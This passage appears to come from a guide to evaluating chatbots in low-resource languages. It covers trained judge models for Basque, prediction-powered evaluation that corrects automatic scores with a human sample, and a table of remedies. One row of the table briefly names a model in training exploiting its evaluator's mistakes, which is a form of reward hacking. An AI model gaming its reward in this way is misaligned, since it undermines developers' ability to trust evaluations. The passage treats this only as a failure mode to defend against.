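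A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better chatbot. Anugraha and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot, one with their 14B reward model and one with a rival that was 10 points less accurate on MM-Eval. Across 23 languages, an LLM judge preferred the first version's answers to GPT-4.1 mini's 45% of the time and the second version's 47% of the time. The first version did better on tests of knowledge and maths.

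The Basque experiments by Zubiaga and colleagues show more clearly when training can backfire. They translated 100,000 English judging examples into Spanish and Basque and trained several models on them, including Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. They used two test sets. In RECON, GPT-4o had written answers meant to deserve a particular score, much as in the training data. In FLASK, people had scored the answers. The table gives correlations with the correct scores in Basque:

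| Judge | RECON (like the training data) | FLASK (human scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untrained as a judge | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained as a judge | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained as a judge | 0.70 | 0.61 |

On RECON, the small trained judge did slightly better than GPT-5.2. On FLASK, its correlation was only half as high. Training made the large Latxa model worse on FLASK, and with each round of training it gave more answers the top score of 5, so a filter using it would accept more and more. (The paper also gives a figure of 0.75 for the untrained 8B model on RECON, so the small model's gain there is uncertain.)

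Results on RECON are weak evidence of agreement with people, because its correct scores are GPT-4o's target scores. A judge can do well on it by learning what a 2 or a 4 looks like for GPT-4o. FLASK is the better guide for a developer whose chatbot gets new kinds of questions, and the best choice on FLASK was the strongest general model without extra training. A small trained judge makes sense for a narrow, stable task, such as scoring answers about one bank's services, if the training examples come from that task.

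The choice of base model mattered more than the language of the training examples. Latxa 8B trained only on English examples reached 0.76 on Basque RECON, while an ordinary Llama 8B trained on Basque examples reached 0.72. So a developer should first look for a model that already handles the language well, even if it has never been used as a judge. Training on all three languages also helped, averaging 0.77 in Basque across the 8B models, compared with 0.72 for Basque alone and 0.64 for English alone, though the mixed set was three times as large.

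### Combining a small human sample with many automatic scores

When no repair makes the evaluator accurate enough, people have to judge some of the answers. The automatic scores may still be useful, because a small human sample can correct their average. This method is called prediction-powered evaluation, and its basic formula is

estimate = average automatic score on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human score − automatic score) on the labelled outputs

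The second part measures the evaluator's error and removes it from the estimate. To compare two chatbots, we replace each score with the difference between their scores on the same prompt.

Suppose chatbots A and B both answer 1,000 Swahili prompts, and people rate both answers to a random 100 of the prompts. On average, the LLM judge scores A 6 points higher than B on the other 900 prompts. On the 100 that people rated, the judge scores A 5 points higher, but people score it only 2 points higher. The judge overstates A's lead by 3 points, so the corrected estimate of the lead is 6 + (2 − 5) = 3 points.

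This version gives a noisy evaluator too much influence. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a weight w to reduce it:

estimate = w × average automatic score (unlabelled) + average of (human score − w × automatic score) (labelled)

If w is 0, the formula uses only the human ratings. If human and automatic differences vary by the same amount, the best weight is

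w = r / (1 + L/U)

where r is the correlation between the human and automatic differences, L is the number of labelled prompts and U the number of unlabelled ones. With r = 0.5, L = 100 and U = 900, w is 0.45, and the estimate becomes 0.45 × 6 + (2 − 0.45 × 5) = 2.45.

If both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 100 human ratings alone have a standard error of 2.0. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.76, so the 100 ratings now do the work of 129. With a weight of 1, the standard error would be 2.11, which is worse than ignoring the judge. (The margin of error is still about 3.5 points, so none of these estimates shows that A is really better.)

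When there are many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, 0.3 saves 9% and 0.1 saves 1%. Since r is squared, even an evaluator that consistently prefers the worse answer can save some ratings.

Gao and colleagues calculated this saving for about 30 metrics on each of several WMT datasets. The best metric saved 16% of the ratings for English to German, 14% for English to Russian, 9% for Chinese to English and 19% for English to Chinese. BLEU, a simple formula that counts matching word sequences, saved between 0.3% and 1.4%. These languages are all well-resourced. The saving should be smaller in a language that the evaluator handles poorly, and a few dollars' worth of extra ratings may help as much. At the 18 cents per rating that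 Li and colleagues paid for African languages, saving 15% of 300 ratings is worth about $8.

More importantly, the estimate isn't biased. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, without human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the human correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

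The method requires the labelled prompts to be a random sample of all the prompts. Otherwise, the correction will fit only the kind that people rated. Both systems should answer the same prompts, because using different ones made the estimates less precise in nearly every case. A standard significance test can also mislead when the sample is very small. In simulations with 20 labelled examples, it gave false alarms 7–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the sign of randomly chosen differences to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5%.

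Prediction-powered evaluation corrects averages, so it can also estimate what share of a chatbot's Swahili answers are acceptable. It doesn't correct the scores of individual answers, so it can't fix a filter or a training reward, which depend on those scores.

### Which remedy to try first

| Failure | First remedy to try | When it won't work |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in one language are too high or too low | An offset or a separate cut-off for that language | The evaluator also separates good answers from bad ones less clearly there |
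| It accepts the wrong language, dialect or script | A separate language or script check | The tool confuses close dialects |
| It misjudges content that it judges well in English | Translate the question and answers into English | The translator loses the detail that matters, or the fault is in the wording |
| It overrates fluent answers that are wrong | A reference answer or a short checklist | The reference is wrong, or the judge can't read the answer well enough to compare |
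| It is near chance, but labelled answers exist | Examples in the prompt, or training a model that already knows the language | Real questions differ from the labelled ones |
| A model in training exploits its mistakes | Put a check for the known fault into the reward, and have a different evaluator grade the result | Nobody has noticed the fault yet |
| It favours one chatbot when comparing averages | Correct the average with a random human sample | The sample is too small to detect the difference |
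| It stays near chance after every remedy | Use human judgments alone | There are too many answers for people to read |
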